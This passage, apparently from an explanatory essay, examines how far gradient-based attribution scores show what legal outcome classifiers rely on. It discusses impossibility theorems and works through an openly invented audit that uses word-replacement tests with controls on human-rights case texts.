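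Legal reasoning also depends on material that these classifiers never receive, especially the Court's earlier judgments. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, compared the types of precedent that judges and neural models rely on, and found that the models predict outcomes reasonably well but use precedent differently from judges. Staliunaite, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, conclude that outcome-prediction models are "not reliably grounded in legal reasoning". That is very likely true, but Namazov and colleagues note that the study's qualitative analysis did not involve legal experts. The evidence from paragraph numbers, the word "represented" and the names of lower courts is stronger, because researchers changed the text and saw the prediction change.

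## What must be added to a score before it is evidence of reliance?

In all the experiments that established what court classifiers rely on, researchers changed the text and ran the classifier again. A better formula for the scores would not necessarily remove the need for this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for a large family of methods, no way of reading the scores can reliably replace these experiments.

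### Three models with the same score

The theorems apply to scoring methods that are both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference input. It is linear if its scores for a model that adds up separate parts follow from the scores for those parts. The theorems also require the model to come from a class that includes functions that bend in many ways, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily meet.

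A rule might use the scores alone to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour, such as whether replacing "detained" with "questioned" would raise the output. Its sensitivity is how often it says "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is how often it says "no" when the true answer is no, each measured on the models that are hardest for it. Ignoring the scores and saying "yes" at random 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorems show that no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a higher sum.

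An example with a one-word input shows why. The word's value is 1 for "detained", 0.8 for "questioned" and 0 for the mask token, which is the reference input. The model's output is linear between neighboring values, and the line from 0.8 to 1 continues beyond 1.

| Model | Output for mask | Output for "questioned" | Output for "detained" | Integrated gradients for "detained" | Gradient at "detained" |
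|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Completeness makes the score 1 in all three models, because the output rises by 1 between the mask and "detained". But replacing "detained" with "questioned" raises the output by 2 in model B and lowers it by 2 in model C. A rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. The same problem occurs with more words. If a model sums a separate function of each word, the integrated-gradients score for a word is the difference between its function's values at the word and at the mask, and the values in between don't affect it.

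The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorems don't cover it, and in this example it does better. Going from "detained" to "questioned" changes the word's value by −0.2. Multiplying this by the gradient gives −0.2, +2 and −2, which are the true changes. They match because the output is a straight line between the two words. If model B had a bend at 0.95, the gradient at 1 would contain no information about the output at 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that one can use the gradient to answer questions about small enough changes, but how small depends on the model, and swapping one word for another is rarely a small change.

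The result concerns the worst case, so integrated gradients may still be useful on the networks people actually train. Bastings and colleagues found settings where the method located planted markers far more often than chance. The theorems also treat inputs as continuous, and the accompanying experiments use tabular data and images rather than text. Still, anyone who relies on the scores needs to know something about the model that rules out cases like B and C, and people usually don't know this about a trained text classifier.

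Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest defining the behaviour of interest and querying the model directly. In the table's example, running the model on "questioned" is enough to answer the question. For a question about many texts, one can change each text in a random sample and count how often the label flips. By a standard statistical bound, 738 texts are enough to estimate the share of flips to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the classifier is. Harder questions take more runs, and one of their examples needs about 20,000. But the number of runs is known in advance, and the answer doesn't depend on any theory of how the network works.

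### Faithful to which change?

In the table, integrated gradients give the right answer about masking "detained" and no answer about replacing it with "questioned". It therefore makes little sense to call the score faithful or unfaithful without naming the change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, builds this into its definition. An attribution is faithful relative to a stated family of interventions, such as masking any one token, and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

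- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the change predicted from the scores differs from the observed change in the logit by at most ξ.
- Validity: the model was trained on the altered inputs, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

This definition is more useful than asking whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, because anyone with access to the model can check agreement by running it. The tolerance has to suit the claim. An error of 0.5 could change the label if the predicted logit after an edit is 0.2, but not if it is 3.

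Guide Labs also claims that gradient methods violate agreement, because a gradient measures infinitesimal changes while people want to know about large ones. This is false as a general claim, because some gradient methods predict some large changes correctly. In the earlier saturated model, whose logit is 4·min(1, x₁) + x₂, gradient × input predicts the effect of zeroing the second word exactly but misses the whole effect of zeroing the first. Integrated gradients get both right. They fail in the model where either of two words is enough, but the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing one word there. A gradient norm predicts neither the size nor the direction of a change, so checking its agreement requires an added rule for turning norms into predictions.

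Elsewhere, the same document says more carefully, and correctly, that methods applied after training can succeed in principle but come with no guarantee. Someone who receives a finished classifier doesn't know over what distance its output is roughly linear, and ordinary training doesn't encourage linearity.

Guide Labs has an interest in this argument because it offers a rival design. Julius Adebayo and Andreas Madsen, two of the authors, worked on the randomisation checks and on retraining tests for text, so they know the problems of gradient scores well. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so it has seen masked inputs in training. It also passes every prediction through a layer of named and unnamed concepts, and each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

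To score the input tokens, however, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients, with the mask token as the reference input. Masked training helps with validity but doesn't guarantee agreement. The published formula moves one token from the mask to its real embedding. If the other tokens stay in place, the score is the effect of masking that token, as in Enguehard's method. If all the tokens move together, the scores divide up their joint effect, and a token's score may be far from the effect of masking it alone. Either way, the design requires training a new model, so it can't show what an existing court classifier relies on.

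### Testing a highlighted word

A score can still help identify which word to test. The court classifier and all the counts in the following example are invented.

An auditor computes gradient norms for 1,000 human-rights cases and finds that "gendarmes" and "hospital" often rank near the top. Gendarmes are police with military status, and only some of the states before the Court have them, so the word could be a marker for the state involved. This would be worrying because some violations are claimed more often against a small number of governments, as Santosh and colleagues point out, but no judge should find a violation because of which government is accused.

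Before looking at any results, the auditor now states the claim to be tested, which is that replacing "gendarmes" with another word for police changes the predicted label more often than comparable edits do. The test uses 400 cases that contain the word and were not used to select it. If the same texts were used for both selection and testing, an accidental pattern in them could both suggest the word and appear to confirm the claim.

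The auditor replaces every occurrence of "gendarmes" with "police officers". The edited account is still grammatical and describes almost the same events, so it resembles the classifier's training texts more closely than an account with masks or gaps would. The auditor then repeats the test with "policemen" and "officers". If only one of the three replacements changed many labels, the cause might be the new word rather than the loss of "gendarmes".

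For comparison, the auditor makes a control edit in each of the same 400 texts, replacing a different noun with a near-synonym. The control noun is one that the scores did not highlight and that occurs about as often as the tested word. The auditor does this 39 times, with a different noun each time, to measure how much rewording alone moves the predictions. "Hospital", which is first replaced with "clinic", gets its own 400 texts and 39 control rounds.

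| Invented results for 400 texts each | "gendarmes" replaced | Range of its control rounds | "hospital" replaced | Range of its control rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 52 | 3 to 14 | 9 | 4 to 13 |
| Average change in probability of a violation | −0.11 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Average size of change, ignoring direction | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

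The test confirms the claim about "gendarmes". An ordinary word would have a 1 in 40 chance of changing more labels than all 39 controls, and the other two replacements for "gendarmes" changed 47 and 55 labels. The 9 labels changed for "hospital" do not look like an effect when compared with the controls. An auditor who tested twenty nominated words this way would need more controls, because even if none of the words mattered, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false confirmation.

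Without controls, it is easy to mistake a favourable score for evidence of reliance. Basu and Chakraborty studied 120 settings where language models wrote out their reasoning step by step, and checked whether raw comprehensiveness gave the same verdict as their test, which compares the score with those of randomly selected steps. The verdicts differed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those the raw score was favourable but the comparison with random steps was not.

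The rows of the table can also give different results. A classifier that is nearly certain about every case may change no labels even when its logits fall a lot, so the logits are worth reporting too. The average change can be zero even when a word raises the probability in half of the texts and lowers it in the other half. The last row would show this.

The auditor can also reverse the edit. She replaces "police officers" with "gendarmes" in 400 texts, and 41 labels change, most of them to "violation". Inserting "represented" into real cases was a test of this kind, though without published counts or controls.

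Even in the confirmed result, 348 of the 400 labels did not change. The result supports the claim that the classifier relies on "gendarmes" in some cases, but it doesn't show that the word decided a particular applicant's case. Showing that requires comparing the classifier's output on that applicant's text with and without the word. If the probability was 0.93 with "gendarmes" and 0.91 without it, the word hardly mattered in that case, even if it changed the label in others.

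### More training runs and more words

The results so far describe one trained classifier, which is enough for an auditor if that classifier is the one in use. A researcher who wants to say that classifiers trained on these cases rely on "gendarmes" has to train several. Suppose five training runs give 52, 44, 61, 6 and 49 changed labels. The claim holds for every classifier except the fourth, which may have learned to use "gendarmerie" instead.

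Comparing heat-maps across the runs would be a poor substitute. *Signal or noise?* trained models with different random seeds on heart traces. All the models performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on just a few parts of the trace.

Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose one training run relies more on "gendarmes" and another, equally accurate one relies more on "gendarmerie". A faithful ranking has to put a different word first for each run, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. The ranking must therefore leave the two words unordered or give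 up either faithfulness or stability. Reporting the counts for each run separately gives up stability, which seems the better choice if the runs differ.

Related words also have to be changed together. Santosh and colleagues used decision trees to predict which articles an applicant had invoked in court cases, and repeatedly removed the trees' most predictive words. Accuracy fell only slightly even after several rounds, because the trees could always use other words on the same topic.

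In the invented example, replacing "gendarmerie" alone changes 6 labels and replacing "gendarmes" alone changes 52, but replacing both changes 95. That is 37 more than the sum of the separate counts, which suggests that in many texts either word was enough to keep the label. Control edits that replace two nouns change 7 to 24 labels. Replacing "hospital", "doctor" and "medical" together changes 11 labels, which is within the range for three-word controls.

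It's best to choose such groups by meaning before the test. Ten words form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a researcher who tries them all will find some that beat the controls by chance.

The claim about "hospital" therefore remains unconfirmed, but medical facts may still play a part. The edited text still describes an injured applicant receiving treatment, and the classifier may respond to that description however it is worded. To test this, the auditor would have to remove the treatment from the account or replace it with something else. This changes the facts, so the control edits would also have to change facts of similar importance.

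A confirmed result has a limit of a different kind, because it doesn't show that the word has any connection with how the Court decides. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which help a model even though they have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose the seriousness of an injury, s, determines the outcome, and the number of sentences about the injury is s + v, where v depends on how wordy the drafter is. Suppose also that the drafter writes "furthermore" v times. A classifier can recover s exactly by subtracting one count from the other:

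$$(s + v) - v = s.$$

Replacing each "furthermore" with "also" would change the classifier's prediction of the Court's decision, even though wordy drafting has nothing to do with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give a non-zero score to such features, called suppressors, and treats this as a defect. The score is correct as evidence of what the classifier relies on, because the classifier does use the word. It would mislead a legal scholar who took it as a finding about the Court.

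### What a low score leaves open

Someone checking a classifier for bias may want to conclude from a low score on "Turkish" that the applicant's nationality played no part in the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues warn against treating a score of zero as evidence that a model doesn't depend on a feature.

Suppose a model's logit for a violation is 1 when the text says "Turkish", 1 when a mask token replaces that word, and −1 when "Norwegian" replaces it. Integrated gradients from the mask token to "Turkish" give the word a score of zero if the other words' contributions don't depend on it, because the logit is the same with either token. If the logit is also flat around the embedding of "Turkish", the gradient norm and gradient × input are zero too. But replacing "Turkish" with "Norwegian" lowers the probability of a violation from 73% to 27% and reverses the label. Masking the word wouldn't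 reveal this either, so the auditor has to choose the replacement that matches the question, which here is another nationality.

Nationality is also easy to infer from the rest of the text. An account may mention Ankara, the Turkish Government, sums in lira and people with Turkish names. If any one of these is enough for the classifier to recognise the state, each may get a low score even though replacing them all would change many predictions. In an invented test on 400 texts, replacing only "Turkish" with "Norwegian" might change 5 labels, while also replacing the place names, personal names and currency might change 66. Some of those 66 changes might occur because the edited accounts no longer make sense, since Norway has no gendarmes and its courts have different names. The auditor should therefore compare this result with equally extensive edits that keep the case in Turkey, such as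 moving it from Ankara to Izmir and giving everyone a different Turkish name.

A word can also have a low score because a nearby word gets the high score instead. The legal expert who inspected heat-maps for Santosh and colleagues noticed that when a sentence contained two words pointing to opposite outcomes, the map seemed to highlight only one. Santosh and colleagues suspect the cause is the way their network splits up long texts, but they did not investigate. The unmarked word might well have been lowering the probability.

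An auditor shouldn't use saliency scores to choose which sensitive words to test. If it would be unacceptable for a classifier to use nationality, ethnicity or sex, the auditor has to test the words that indicate them, however low those words rank.

A direct test can't prove that a word is never used, but unlike a low saliency score, it can put an upper limit on how often replacing the word changes the label. If the replacement changes none of the labels in 400 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of change is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 75 changed labels in 10,000 such cases, and the limit holds only for the replacement tested.

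### Is it cheaper to test every word?

Occlusion removes or masks one word at a time and records how the output changes. It needs no gradient, and each result measures the effect of a specific change to the text. A 1,000-word case takes 1,001 runs of the classifier, including one on the original text. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three runs.

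In the invented audit, nominating words from 1,000 cases of this length takes the equivalent of 3,000 runs with gradients and about a million with occlusion. Confirming one word takes another 17,200 runs, because each of the 400 texts needs an original run, three replacements and 39 controls. With two nominations, the whole audit takes 37,400 runs if it starts from gradients and about 1,035,000, roughly 28 times as many, if it starts from occlusion. With twenty nominations, confirmation takes 344,000 runs under either method, so starting from occlusion takes only about four times as many runs in total.

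Starting with a gradient saves runs, but a flat gradient can miss a word that occlusion would find. Occlusion, in turn, overlooks two words that can stand in for each other, and its results depend on how the classifier responds to a mask. For a 20-word sentence, occlusion takes only 21 runs, so there is little reason to start with a gradient. For longer texts, an auditor can mask whole paragraphs first. A 1,000-word account with 40 equal paragraphs takes 40 masked runs, and testing every word in the three most influential paragraphs takes another 75.
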